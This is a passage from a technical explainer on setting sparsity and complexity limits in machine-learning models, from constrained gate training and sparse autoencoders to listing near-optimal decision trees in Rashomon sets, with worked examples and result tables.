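A neural network may have millions of weights, far too many for the searches that find the best small tree or points score. Instead, the weights are trained together by *gradient descent*, which repeatedly calculates how a tiny change in each weight would affect the error and moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. This calculation can't show which way to move the weights to reduce the number of non-zero weights because that number, like the number of leaves in a tree, changes only in whole steps.

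### Random gates

In 2018, Louizos, Welling and Kingma avoided this problem by multiplying each weight by a random number from 0 to 1, called a gate. Training adjusts the probability that each gate is open (above zero). The expected number of open gates is the sum of these probabilities, so it changes smoothly as they change. Several weights can share a gate, so that closing it removes a whole neuron or, in an image network, a filter (a group of weights that responds to one visual pattern).

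To set a gate, the program draws a random number $u$ between 0 and 1 and calculates

$$s = \operatorname{sigmoid}\!\left(1.5\,\log\frac{\phi\,u}{1-u}\right), \qquad z = \min\big(1,\ \max(0,\ 1.2\,s - 0.1)\big)$$

where $\operatorname{sigmoid}(a) = 1/(1+e^{-a})$ and $\phi$ is the number that training adjusts. The formula for the gate $z$ stretches $s$ to a range from −0.1 to 1.1 and cuts off both ends, so a gate can be exactly 0 or exactly 1. With $\phi = 1$, draws of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 give gates of 0, 0.5 and 1. The probability that a gate is open is

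$$P(z \neq 0) = \operatorname{sigmoid}(\log \phi + 1.6)$$

which is 83 percent for $\phi = 1$, 50 percent for $\phi = 0.2$ and 9 percent for $\phi = 0.02$. After training, the builder fixes each gate at its median value and deletes everything behind a gate of zero.

### A limit that adjusts its own penalty

Louizos and colleagues put a fixed penalty on the expected number of open gates, which brings back the tuning problem. Gallego-Posada, Ramirez and colleagues (2022), in *Controlled Sparsity via Constrained Optimization*, replaced the penalty with a limit on density, here the expected share of gates that are open:

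$$\min_{\theta,\,\phi} \; L(\theta, \phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(\phi) \leq \epsilon$$

Here $\theta$ is the weights, $L$ is the average training loss over the random gates, $d$ is the density and $\epsilon$ is the constraint level. A level of 0.3 allows at most 30 percent of the gates to be open. The builder can set one level for the whole network or a separate level for each layer.

Gradient descent cannot handle a limit directly, so the researchers combined the loss and the limit in a single expression, the *Lagrangian*:

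$$\min_{\theta,\,\phi} \; \max_{\lambda \geq 0} \; L(\theta, \phi) + \lambda\,\big(d(\phi) - \epsilon\big)$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ does the job of a penalty coefficient, but it changes during training. Each training step makes two updates:

$$(\theta, \phi) \leftarrow (\theta, \phi) - \eta_{\text{model}}\, \nabla \big[L + \lambda\, d\big], \qquad \lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta_{\lambda}\,(d - \epsilon)\big)$$

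The update to the weights and gates is ordinary training with a penalty of $\lambda$. The update to the multiplier raises $\lambda$ when the density is above the limit and lowers it when the density is below. The step sizes $\eta_{\text{model}}$ and $\eta_{\lambda}$ scale the two updates. Ramirez and colleagues point out that a fixed penalty is the special case $\eta_{\lambda} = 0$.

In the following invented run, the limit is 50 percent and the multiplier starts at zero. To keep the example short, $\eta_{\lambda}$ is 1, which is far larger than in practice.

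| Step | Density | Density minus limit | Multiplier after the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | +0.40 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 80% | +0.30 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 65% | +0.15 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 53% | +0.03 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 48% | −0.02 | 0.86 |

At step 5 the network meets the limit, but the multiplier is still close to its peak and keeps closing gates. Even if the density stayed at 48 percent, the multiplier would need another 43 steps to reach zero. Gallego-Posada and colleagues therefore added a restart, which sets the multiplier to zero as soon as the density is at or below the limit:

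$$\lambda \leftarrow \begin{cases} \lambda + \eta_{\lambda}\,(d - \epsilon) & \text{if } d > \epsilon \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With the restart, the multiplier after step 5 is 0, so training minimizes only the loss. If the density then drifts up to 51 percent, the multiplier rises to 0.01 and starts to push the density back down. The researchers trained a small digit-recognition network with a density limit of 30 percent. Without restarts, the density fell well below the limit, but with restarts it bounced slightly and settled near 30 percent.

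### Results on image networks

The researchers compared limits with penalties on ResNet18, a standard image network with 11.3 million weights, using TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs. The table shows the average density over three runs when each layer had its own limit or penalty term. The two halves of the table come from separate experiments.

| Penalty coefficient | Density reached | Density limit | Density reached |
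|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 87.8% | 80% | 79.7% |
| 0.001 | 86.9% | 65% | 65.3% |
| 0.01 | 78.8% | 50% | 50.4% |
| 0.1 | 35.9% | 35% | 35.4% |
| 1 | Training failed | 20% | 23.0% |

Raising the penalty a hundredfold, from 0.0001 to 0.01, lowered the density by only nine points. The next tenfold increase lowered it by 43 points, and the one after that closed every gate in at least one layer, which ruined the network. The limits controlled density much better, although the result for the strictest limit was off by three points. With a single limit for the whole network, every result was within 0.7 points of its target.

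Because the penalties were a factor of ten apart, a finer search could have found densities between 36 and 79 percent, as the seven-run search described earlier did for a smaller network. The experiment therefore shows how much searching the limit saves. The limit may also improve accuracy. At a density of about 35 percent, the constrained network misclassified 45.2 percent of validation images and the penalised one 48.7 percent, though the penalised network needed only about half as many calculations per image.

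A limit on the fraction of open gates does not directly set the fraction of weights kept, because removing a filter also removes the weights in the next layer that apply to its output. If 80 percent of the filters remain in one layer and 70 percent in the next, the second layer keeps only about 56 percent of its weights. One ResNet18 with half its gates open kept a third of its weights.

On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, the researchers trained ResNet50, a network with 25.5 million weights and 48 layers that they could thin out. They compared their method with *magnitude pruning*, which deletes the filters with the smallest weights from a fully trained network. Pruning reaches any chosen size exactly, but the network usually needs more training afterwards. The table gives the best validation accuracy. The original network scored 76.1 percent.

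| Density limit | One limit for the network | A limit for each layer | Pruned by layer, no retraining | Pruned by layer, 20 passes of retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 75.3% | 75.0% | 61.3% | 75.3% |
| 70% | 74.5% | 73.0% | 2.2% | 73.9% |
| 50% | 72.5% | 72.1% | 0.3% | 70.8% |
| 30% | 70.4% | 68.3% | 0.1% | 65.3% |

With a separate density limit on each layer, the constrained networks did slightly worse than retrained pruned networks at densities of 90 and 70 percent, but better at 50 and 30 percent. Longer retraining might narrow the gap at 30 percent, where the pruned network gained two points between the tenth and twentieth passes. The researchers did not test penalties on ImageNet because tuning them would have taken too much computation.

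All eight constrained networks ended above their limits, by up to 1.4 points. A builder who cannot exceed 30 percent should therefore set the limit a little lower.

### Objections to the constrained method

The multiplier and the density can oscillate. The multiplier rises until the density drops below the limit, then falls until the density climbs back above it, and in a non-convex problem these oscillations are not guaranteed to die out. They faded quickly in the image experiments. But in the earlier cosine example, where no fixed penalty works, plain updates of the multiplier also fail to settle. Ramirez and colleagues had to damp the oscillations by making the multiplier depend on the current violation as well as the accumulated total. With enough damping, the method found the right answer at every limit they tried.

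The method replaces the penalty coefficient with other settings, the multiplier's step size and perhaps the strength of the damping, but these are easier to get right. In the classification task with a 70 percent requirement, none of 20 penalty coefficients hit the target, while 15 of the same 20 values worked as step sizes. The other five were too small for the multiplier to grow fast enough. A poor step size can make training slow or unstable, but it doesn't change the stated limit. The method also adds little computation. In one sparsity experiment, a constrained run took 8.30 minutes and a penalised run took 8.17.

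An earlier team had run hundreds of experiments with the gates on ResNet50 and got either accurate networks with no sparsity or sparse networks that were no better than guessing. For one large network, Gallego-Posada and colleagues raised the step size for the gates from 0.1 to 6. At 0.1, almost no gate ended with a median of zero, so the finished network would have been almost fully dense despite a limit of 70 percent. They also stopped weight decay, a routine penalty on large weights, from affecting the gates, because it had been closing about 60 percent of the gates in a layer when the limit called for 30 percent.

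A limit on the number of parts in a network still holds when the network is applied to new cases, just as a decision tree keeps the same number of leaves. But the number of parts in use can differ between training, which uses random gates, and the fixed network used afterwards, so the builder should check the finished network.

Even at a density of 30 percent, the ResNet50 image network has about eight million weights. Nobody can follow a prediction through that many, so density is useless as a proxy for interpretability at this scale. It is a sensible measure for saving storage and computation, which is what Gallego-Posada and colleagues wanted to do.

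### Tree regularisation

An early attempt to make networks simpler for readers, now mainly of historical interest, measured complexity with a decision tree. Wu, Hughes and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond Sparsity*, trained networks whose predictions a small tree could imitate. Their training objective was

$$\min_{W} \; \text{loss}(W) + \lambda\,\Omega(W)$$

where $W$ stands for the network's weights. To calculate $\Omega(W)$, the program fits a tree to the network's own yes-or-no predictions and takes the average number of questions that the tree asks per case. This number does not change smoothly with the weights, so gradient descent cannot use it. The researchers therefore trained a second, small network to estimate it from the weights of the first, and used the smooth estimate as the penalty.

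The coefficient $\lambda$ still needed tuning, and the useful values were large and differed between tasks. The researchers showed trees for $\lambda = 2{,}000$ on hospital data and reported stable trees at 7,000 on simulated data.

The hospital data covered 11,786 intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Each hour, the network received 35 vital signs and laboratory results and predicted five outcomes, including death in hospital and the use of a ventilator. When the trees imitating the network used two to ten yes-or-no tests on average, tree regularisation gave an AUC 0.05 to 0.1 higher than ordinary penalties on the weights. It also beat decision trees trained directly on the data, but those were greedy trees, so the comparison does not show that the network would beat an optimal tree of the same size.

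The researchers showed two of the trees to a sepsis specialist. The ventilator tree made sense to him because it relied on measures of breathing. The tree for predicting deaths puzzled him because it rated some young patients without organ failure as high risk and some with organ failure as low risk. His reaction led to ideas about what the records had left out.

Those odd predictions may have come from the tree and not the network, because the two models' predictions differed on 19 percent of test cases for death in hospital and on 7 to 12 percent for the other sepsis outcomes. Rudin's objection to explaining one model with another fully applies here. The penalty makes the network easier for a tree to imitate, but the doctor still reads the tree while the network makes the predictions.

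### Fixing the number of active features

Research on language models has moved more decisively from penalties to stated limits. At each *token* (a word or part of a word), a language model's internal state is a long list of numbers, called activations, that rarely mean anything individually. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network trained to convert this list into a much longer list of features, nearly all zero, and then rebuild the original list from the few that are not zero. Researchers hope each feature will match one recognisable idea.

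Early versions used an L1 penalty, the same kind as the lasso:

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j |z_j|$$

Here $x$ is the original list, $\hat{x}$ is the rebuilt one and $z_j$ is the strength of feature $j$. As with the lasso, $\lambda$ controls the number of active features only indirectly. It also shrinks the strengths of the features that remain active, which makes the rebuilt list less accurate.

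*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) drops the penalty and keeps exactly the $k$ strongest features for each token. The idea comes from *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (Makhzani and Frey, 2013). If $k$ is 2 and five features have strengths of 0.9, 3.1, 0.2, 2.2 and 1.0, the program keeps 3.1 and 2.2 and sets the rest to zero. Without the penalty, the training objective contains only the reconstruction error.

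To test for shrinkage, the researchers froze the set of active features and found the strengths that best reconstructed the activations. In autoencoders trained with the L1 penalty, these strengths were higher on average than the trained ones. Autoencoders with a fixed $k$ showed no such bias. Correcting the strengths closed only part of the gap in reconstruction error between the two methods, so shrinkage was not the penalty's only drawback.

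One drawback of a fixed count is that every token gets exactly $k$ features, whether it is a comma or a technical term. Gao and colleagues would have preferred to limit the average number per token. With a smaller $k$, simple word patterns explained each feature better, but each feature's effects on the model's output were more diffuse.

*Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026) keeps the fixed count to avoid shrinkage when studying how language models reason, while *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026) adds sparsity penalties to a fixed $k$ for image models. Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, limit an average instead, using a Lagrangian like the one for gates. Their autoencoder describes the difference between two texts, such as two product descriptions that differ in colour and texture but not in shape. They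 wanted to limit the average number of active features, but that number does not change smoothly, so they limited the features' average total strength, which does not fix the exact count.

Even a very large autoencoder describes a model imperfectly. The OpenAI team trained one with 16 million features on GPT-4's activations. When they replaced those activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions, GPT-4's predictions became only as good as those of a model trained with about 10 percent as much computation as GPT-4.

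### Transformers with few connections

A more direct approach is to make the language model itself sparse. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers, the design common to modern language models, on Python code at OpenAI. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each block and set the others to zero. They gradually reduced the number kept until, in the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 remained. This method fixes the number of non-zero weights exactly, without gates or a multiplier.

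The researchers then looked for *circuits*, the parts of a model that carry out one task. They wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to close a piece of text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they removed as many parts as possible while keeping the error below a set level, then counted the remaining connections. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary dense models that predicted code equally well.

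The circuit for quotation marks has 12 parts and nine connections. Early in the model, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Near the end, a component that copies information between tokens uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark. It copies the second neuron's output, which determines whether the closing mark is single or double.

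Reading a circuit can help predict a model's mistakes. The circuit that determines how many brackets close a list estimates nesting depth by averaging over all the preceding tokens. The researchers reasoned that a long list would dilute this average and make the model close too few brackets. The full model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability.

The researchers chose three tasks for close study because the circuits looked simple, so these examples are favourable. Each task took about a day of work. The researchers acknowledge that circuit size is only a proxy for interpretability. The parts of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and the task uses nine of them. The main parts of the bracket circuit have 283, so tracing it without a specific task in mind would be hard.

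Among models of the same total size, those with fewer non-zero weights had smaller circuits but made worse predictions. A larger model with the same number of non-zero weights had smaller circuits and made better predictions, but needed more computation. Sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability, and the researchers do not expect them ever to match the leading models. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, reports that it is still difficult to keep sparse models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

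A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026), examined single weights instead of circuits. The researchers switched off one weight at a time and had a language model describe where in the text this changed the predictions. To pass a test on new text, a description had to meet two thresholds: switching the weight back on only where the description applied had to undo at least 75 percent of the damage, and switching it back on everywhere else could undo at most 25 percent. The description also had to cover no more than half of the text, to rule out vague answers.

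| Model | Non-zero weights with a reliable description |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse code model | 15.0% |
| Sparse model trained on simple stories | 9.6% |
| Dense model trained on the same stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a dense general model | 0.4% |

The two story models make the fairest comparison, because they share a design and training text. Part of the difference may come from measurement, since a single weight in a dense model usually has such a tiny effect that any description of it is hard to confirm. Even in OpenAI's sparse model, 85 percent of the remaining weights had no short description that passed the test.

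## Can people choose from many good models instead of tuning towards one?

The methods described so far return one model for each penalty or limit, so the builder must choose a size before anyone sees the alternatives. For tables of patient or credit records, a computer can instead produce a range of good models for doctors or credit officers to compare. It can tune towards several goals at once or list every model that performs nearly as well as the best.

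### Tuning with several goals

Schneider, Bischl and Thomas (2023), in *Multi-Objective Optimization of Performance and Interpretability of Tabular Supervised Machine Learning Models*, tune for accuracy and for three measures of complexity. Each measure runs from 0 to 1, and lower values mean a simpler model:

- *Features used* is the share of the available features that can change the prediction.
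- *Interactions* is the share of all pairs of features in which the effect of one depends on the value of the other.
- *Non-monotone effects* is the share of the available features that can raise the prediction over part of their range and lower it over another part.

Ordinary settings control these properties only loosely, so the researchers let the search control them directly. A separate switch for every pair of features would give too many combinations, so they divide the features into groups. Only features in the same group may interact, and one group holds the features that the model leaves out. Features in a group share a monotonicity rule, because interacting with an unrestricted feature could make a restricted feature's effect non-monotonic.

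Suppose there are ten features, and a model uses three of them in two groups. One group contains age and drug dose, with no monotonicity rule. The other contains only blood pressure, and the model must never predict a lower risk when blood pressure rises. The model uses 3 of 10 features and allows 1 of 45 possible pairwise interactions, the one between age and drug dose. Its score for non-monotone effects is 2 out of 10, because the measure counts every feature the model uses without a rule, even if that feature's effect rises steadily.

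The search, called EAGGA, works like selective breeding. It starts with 100 combinations of groups and training settings, using quick checks of the data to guess which features matter and which pairs interact. It then creates ten new combinations at a time by copying groups from one combination into another and moving some features at random. It trains a model for each and keeps the combinations that offer the best and most varied trade-offs.

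#### The test on twenty tasks

The researchers used their search to train XGBoost models on 20 yes-or-no prediction tasks with between 4 and 970 features. They compared the results with four other kinds of model:

- the explainable boosting machine (EBM), an additive model made from many small trees
- the elastic net, a linear model that combines the lasso penalty with a penalty on the squared coefficients
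- the random forest, which averages many trees trained on random samples of the data
- ordinary XGBoost, tuned only for accuracy

Each method had eight hours on one processor. The researchers repeated every run ten times and compared the models on a third of the data, which the search had not used. One model *dominates* another if it is at least as good on all four goals and better on at least one.

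| Competing model | Runs in which the search found a model that dominated it | The same, with interactions of at most two features |
|---|---|---|
| EBM | 46% | 36% |
| Elastic net | 30% | 28% |
| Random forest | 81% | 74% |
| XGBoost | 40% | 31% |

The competing models together never dominated every model in the search's set. But the comparison favoured the search in several ways. The researchers did not tune the random forest, and they used the EBM's default settings when the first round of tuning took more than eight hours. They also gave every EBM the worst possible score for features used and for non-monotone effects, so a model could dominate an EBM just by matching its AUC without having more interactions. Even so, the search found no such model in more than half of the runs.

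XGBoost tuned for the same four goals, but without the groups, is a closer comparison. The group search usually offered trade-offs at least as good, and often much better. It did worse only on tasks with few features, where there is less to gain from selecting features.

The main benefit for users is the range of models. In one run, the task was to predict days with high ozone levels from 72 features, which form 2,556 pairs. The table shows four of the 16 models the search found, followed by the competitors.

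| Model | AUC | Features used | Interacting pairs | Non-monotone features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group search | 0.802 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Group search | 0.872 | 6 | 15 | 0 |
| Group search | 0.878 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Group search | 0.906 | 31 | about 380 | 31 |
| Elastic net | 0.894 | 57 | 0 | 0 |
| EBM | 0.902 | 72 | about 20 | 72 |
| Random forest | 0.839 | 72 | 2,556 | 72 |
| XGBoost | 0.915 | 72 | 2,556 | 72 |

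Only the random forest was dominated in this run. Still, a forecaster could see that a model with five features and no interactions came within 0.04 of XGBoost's AUC. Such a model may still be hard to read because it can combine many trees. Schneider and colleagues acknowledge that low scores on the three measures do not guarantee an interpretable model, and that experts must check whether the groups make sense.

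#### What EBMs can do now

Some of the 2023 paper's criticisms of EBMs are out of date. Schneider and colleagues wrote that EBMs cannot enforce monotonicity during training, but InterpretML's current reference page for *ExplainableBoostingRegressor* lists an option that does this. A changelog reproduced by Safety CLI lists the option as new in a release that also raised the default number of training rounds from 5,000 to 25,000. Schneider and colleagues give the default as 5,000, so their claim was probably correct at the time.

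InterpretML recommends correcting a curve after training rather than constraining it during training. If training forces one feature's curve to rise, the model may compensate through a correlated feature, which hides the problem from the reader. The correction changes only one curve at a time, so a builder who needs a feature's whole effect to be monotone must also exclude every interaction that includes it.

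The paper also stated that EBMs cannot be sparse, because training takes each feature in turn. Since February 2024, training has by default spent most steps on whichever feature helps most, but every feature still gets some turns, so training alone is unlikely to leave any out. Users can make a trained EBM as small as they like by deleting features or individual terms, though this loses some accuracy.

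InterpretML's *Hyperparameters* advises choosing the number of interactions for interpretability, for example by starting with too many and dropping the least important. The default for classification is three interactions per feature, or 216 for the ozone data. More interactions tend to improve accuracy, so someone who tunes this setting only for accuracy will often end up with more than anyone can read.

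### Learning settings from related datasets

An organisation that trains many similar models could learn which settings work well across all of them. A hospital group might build a separate tree for each hospital, for instance. Balcan and Sharma (2024), in *Learning accurate and interpretable decision trees*, study how many earlier datasets this would take. They include size in the goal, which is to minimise

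$$\mathbb{E}_{D}\big[\text{error}(T_D) + \eta \cdot \text{leaves}(T_D)\big]$$

where $T_D$ is the tree that the chosen settings produce on dataset $D$, and $\eta$ is the error on new cases that the organisation would accept to save one leaf. The settings are the pruning penalty and two numbers, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, that determine how the greedy program measures the mix of outcomes in a group:

$$g(p) \propto \frac{1}{\alpha - 1}\left(1 - \Big(\sum_i p_i^{\alpha}\Big)^{\beta}\right)$$

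Here $p_i$ is the share of cases with outcome $i$. With $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$, this is the Gini impurity that CART uses. Other values give other common measures or new ones.

Balcan and Sharma prove that settings chosen on $N$ datasets come within $\epsilon$ of the best possible average, with probability at least $1-\delta$, if $N$ is of the order of

$$\frac{1}{\epsilon^2}\Big(t\,\big(\log|F| + \log t + c\log(B+c)\big) + \log\tfrac{1}{\delta}\Big)$$

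where $t$ is the number of questions in the tree before pruning, $|F|$ is the number of possible questions, $c$ is the number of outcomes and $B$ is the largest $\beta$ allowed. The guarantee assumes that all the datasets, including future ones, come from the same fixed distribution. A new hospital with very different patients would fall outside it. It also assumes that the builder finds the settings that are truly best on the earlier datasets.

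The formula leaves out a constant factor. If that factor were 1, a tree with 15 questions chosen from 100 possible ones, two outcomes, $B = 8$, $\epsilon = 0.05$ and $\delta = 0.05$ would need about 73,000 datasets, which is more than any hospital group has. This is a worst-case upper limit, so fewer may be enough in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that. It also covers only the average over many datasets, so the tree for any one hospital could still be much larger than its staff want.

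The experiments do not test the hospital case either, because they use random subsets of four small public datasets rather than data from separate sources. On a dataset of 178 wines, the best values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ gave a test accuracy of 96.6 percent, compared with 89.1 percent for Gini impurity. The researchers appear to have chosen those values from a grid based on test accuracy, which would exaggerate the gain.

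### Listing every good tree

The *Rashomon set* contains all the models in a class whose performance is within a chosen tolerance of the best one. It takes its name from a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. For decision trees with a depth limit, the usual definition is

$$R = \{\,T : C(T) \leq (1+\tau)\,C(T^*)\,\}, \qquad C(T) = \text{error rate} + \lambda \cdot \text{leaves}(T)$$

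where $T^*$ is the optimal tree and $\tau$ is the tolerance. If the optimal tree costs 0.20, a tolerance of 10 percent admits every tree that costs at most 0.22.

For the 20 patients in the section on trees, recovery depends on two drugs. With at most two splits per path and a penalty of 0.05 per leaf, the optimal tree has an objective value of 0.20. A tolerance of 10 percent gives a set of two trees. One splits on drug A and then drug B, the other splits in the opposite order, and both make the same prediction for every patient. A tolerance of 50 percent raises the limit to 0.30 and expands the set to seven trees. Four of the five new trees replace the second drug split with age in one branch, and the fifth splits only on age.

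TreeFARMS (Xin et al., 2022) was the first program to list the whole set of good sparse trees. It extends the search for one optimal tree. After finding the lowest objective value, it goes through the possible questions again, group by group, and discards a question only if every tree that uses it must exceed the limit. In the example, a solver looking for one optimal tree could drop age at an estimated objective value of 0.20, but TreeFARMS has to keep exploring trees that use age because 0.20 is below its limit of 0.22.

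#### Best trees first

Arslan, van der Linden and colleagues (2025), in *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees*, point out that TreeFARMS requires the user to set a tolerance in advance and does not produce trees in order of objective value. The user gets too few trees if the tolerance is too small, but if it is too large, the program may run out of time, possibly before it finds the best ones. SORTeD produces the best trees first, so a user can stop after 100.

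It does this by keeping a sorted list of partial trees for each group of cases. Suppose the first question is whether a patient took drug A. For the patients who took it, the best options are to ask about drug B (with a score of 0.10, where lower is better), ask about age (0.20) or stop (0.30). The patients who did not take it have the same options with the same scores.

1. SORTeD combines the cheapest option from each list, which gives a tree that costs 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20.
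2. It moves one place down either list. Both moves give a tree that costs 0.30.
3. It returns one of these trees and keeps the other in a queue. It works out more expensive combinations only if the user asks for more trees.

The program does the same for every possible first question and always returns the available tree with the lowest objective value. It also counts how often pairs of features occur together, so it can calculate the objective values of all two-level trees without repeatedly dividing the data.

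Arslan and colleagues requested sets of ten to a million trees on 30 datasets. SORTeD was up to 100 times faster than TreeFARMS, and most runs took less than ten seconds even at a depth of five.

#### Approximating the set

Heile, McTavish and colleagues (2026), in *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS*, save far more time by accepting that they may miss a few trees. For each possible question, PRAXIS uses a modified version of LicketySPLIT to quickly build a good tree for each of the two resulting groups. If the two trees' objective values add up to more than the limit, it discards the question. For the 20 patients, the quick trees after a first question about age have objective values of 0.15 each. Their total of 0.30 is over the limit of 0.22, so PRAXIS discards that question immediately.

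PRAXIS returns only trees within the limit, but it can miss one when the quick method does badly on a group for which a much better tree exists. To reduce this risk, whenever PRAXIS finds a better tree for one group, it searches the other group again with a looser limit.

The table gives running times for a depth limit of five, a penalty of 0.02 per leaf and a tolerance of 3 percent. RESPLIT is an earlier approximate method from the SPLIT researchers. "Unfinished" means the program needed more than 90 hours or 200 gigabytes of memory.

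| Dataset | Cases | Yes-or-no features | PRAXIS | RESPLIT | SORTeD | TreeFARMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS rearrest | 4,966 | 44 | 0.09 seconds | 12 seconds | 7 seconds | 65 seconds |
| Taxi | 1,224,158 | 27 | 1.2 seconds | 32 seconds | 6 minutes | 12.5 seconds |
| Credit | 30,000 | 225 | 26 seconds | 39 minutes | 18 hours | Unfinished |
| Churn | 5,000 | 472 | 35 seconds | 43 minutes | 34 hours | Unfinished |
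| Higgs | 11,000,000 | 84 | 40 minutes | Unfinished | Unfinished | Unfinished |

SORTeD's advantage over TreeFARMS was less consistent here than in its own tests. TreeFARMS finished only four of the 24 datasets in the main comparison, but it was faster than SORTeD on three of them, each of which had more than 65,000 cases.

Heile and colleagues could check PRAXIS against the complete set on 22 datasets. With the settings in the table, it found essentially every tree on 20 of them and at least 99.4 percent on average on the other two. With a penalty of 0.005 per leaf, the lowest average was 98.4 percent. The share of trees it finds is unknown for problems that the exact programs could not finish, where an approximation is most useful. On two of those problems, PRAXIS found more than a million trees better than RESPLIT's best.

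### Good models that no setting produces

Training with many different settings and keeping every model that performs well generally finds only part of the Rashomon set, as Ewald, Binder and colleagues (2026) explain in *CASHomon Sets*. On a given dataset, a training procedure produces one model for each combination of settings, and many good models do not come from any combination.

They illustrate this with an elastic net that has two features and 30 cases. In the full population, the outcome is the sum of the two features plus noise, so the best coefficients are 1 and 1, with a typical error of 0.5. Every linear model is a point on a plot with one coefficient on each axis. The models with an error of at most 0.65 fill an ellipse around the best one. The elastic net's settings produce a different region, which only partly overlaps the ellipse. This region stretches from the best-fitting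 model towards zero because stronger penalties shrink the coefficients.

For example, a model with coefficients of 1.6 and 0.8 has an error of about 0.57, well within the limit. It gives the first feature twice the weight of the second, which an expert might have good reason to prefer. With unlimited data, no elastic-net setting would produce it, because the model with coefficients of 1 and 1 has a lower error and a lower penalty, whether the penalty adds up the coefficients (2 against 2.4) or their squares (2 against 3.2).

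Pruning can also miss good trees. It never produced the perfect four-leaf trees for the 20 patients. Tuning with several goals can miss good models too, although switches for features, interactions and monotonicity let it reach more models than ordinary settings do.

One advantage of varying the settings is that it works for any kind of model. Ewald and colleagues searched six kinds at once, including neural networks and two types of tree, and kept models within 5 percent of the best performance overall. For the breast cancer and car evaluation data, no optimal sparse tree performed well enough to qualify. Every tree in a list of near-optimal trees can therefore perform clearly worse than another kind of model would.

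### Choosing the tolerance and the penalty

A builder who lists many good trees must still choose a tolerance and a penalty per leaf, and the penalty limits which tree sizes appear. Suppose the optimal tree has eight leaves and an error of 20 percent. With a penalty of 0.02 per leaf, its error plus penalty is 0.36, and a tolerance of 3 percent admits trees with a total of up to 0.3708. A seven-leaf tree can then have an error of up to about 23.1 percent, but a nine-leaf tree can have at most about 19.1 percent. A nine-leaf tree with the same 20 percent error as the optimal tree would be left out, even if a doctor found its questions more natural.

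A tolerance can include models that no penalty produces, but it may have to be very large. In the earlier example, no penalty produced the best three-leaf tree. With a penalty of one percentage point per leaf, that tree's error plus penalty is 37 points and the optimal tree's is 14, so the tolerance would have to be 164 percent to include it. The smallest tolerance that would include it is 28 percent, at a penalty of ten points per leaf.

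SORTeD replaces the tolerance with a number of trees, which is easier to choose, but it keeps the penalty per leaf. A builder can set this penalty very low and remove the trees that are too large afterwards, but this makes the list longer and slower to produce.

### Reading a list of a million trees

A Rashomon set can contain more than a trillion trees, even with only ten features and a depth of four. Arslan and colleagues regard anything over a million as impractical to analyse. At one minute per tree, a doctor working eight hours every day would need more than five years to read a million. Many of the trees would also be near-duplicates, like the two that split on the same drugs in a different order.

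People need to filter the list of good models. If a clinic requires a tree that uses blood pressure and avoids a costly scan, a computer can check a million trees for both conditions without running a new search. This helps when users recognise a requirement only after seeing a model that breaks it. When many models perform about equally well, at least one of them is also more likely to be simple.

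A short list of good models may be enough for some purposes. On 26 of 29 datasets, the five most important features in the best 100 trees were largely the same as in the best 10,000. The single best tree's top five features largely matched those of the best 10,000 on 19 datasets.

### Picking a winner by luck or by preference

Choosing from a long list can cause overfitting even when every tree on it is small. If a builder tests a million trees on the same 1,000 held-out patients, the lowest error is probably due partly to luck. Under the bound from the section on points scores, the true error of a single tree chosen in advance is, with 95 percent confidence, at most 3.9 percentage points above its measured error. The margin rises to 6.2 points for the best of 100 trees and 9.2 for the best of a million.

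Karl and colleagues recommend keeping a final test set that plays no part in the search or the choice, as Schneider and colleagues did. This gives an unbiased estimate of how well the chosen model performs, although it doesn't prevent choosing a model that scored well by chance. Picking a tree because it makes medical sense, rather than for its measured accuracy, also reduces the problem.

A free choice among good models can also hide a preference. In *Fairness and Sparsity within Rashomon sets*, Langlade, Ferry and colleagues (2025) found that models within one percentage point of the best training accuracy ranged from very favourable to clearly unfavourable towards a protected group. A lender could pick an unfavourable model and truthfully say that hardly any model was more accurate. If the lender writes down a selection rule before anyone sees the models, an auditor can check whether the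 choice followed it.

### Different answers for the same person

Two models with the same accuracy can make different predictions for the same loan applicant. When two yes-or-no models disagree about a case, one of them is wrong, so the number of disagreements cannot exceed their combined errors. If the best model has an error of 10 percent and the tolerance is one percentage point, another model in the set can disagree with it on up to 21 percent of cases. Langlade and colleagues cite a proof that models can disagree this much, although most pairs may disagree far less.

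Good models can also rely on different features. In the rearrest data, Ewald and colleagues found that two features about prior offences ranged from irrelevant in some near-optimal trees to most important in others. A defendant told that prior offences decided the case may not learn that an equally accurate tree would not have used them.

This disagreement exists whether or not the models are listed. An organisation that trains only one model makes the same arbitrary choice without noticing it. With the list, it can find the applicants whose outcome depends on which model it picks and have a person review those cases, though this may be expensive if there are many.

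### Searching for a property without listing the models

When users can state what they want, a solver can look for it directly. Langlade and colleagues first find the lowest possible training error and then solve a second problem:

$$\min_{h} \; \text{gap}(h) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{size}(h) \leq k, \quad \text{error}(h) \leq \text{error}(h^*) + \epsilon$$

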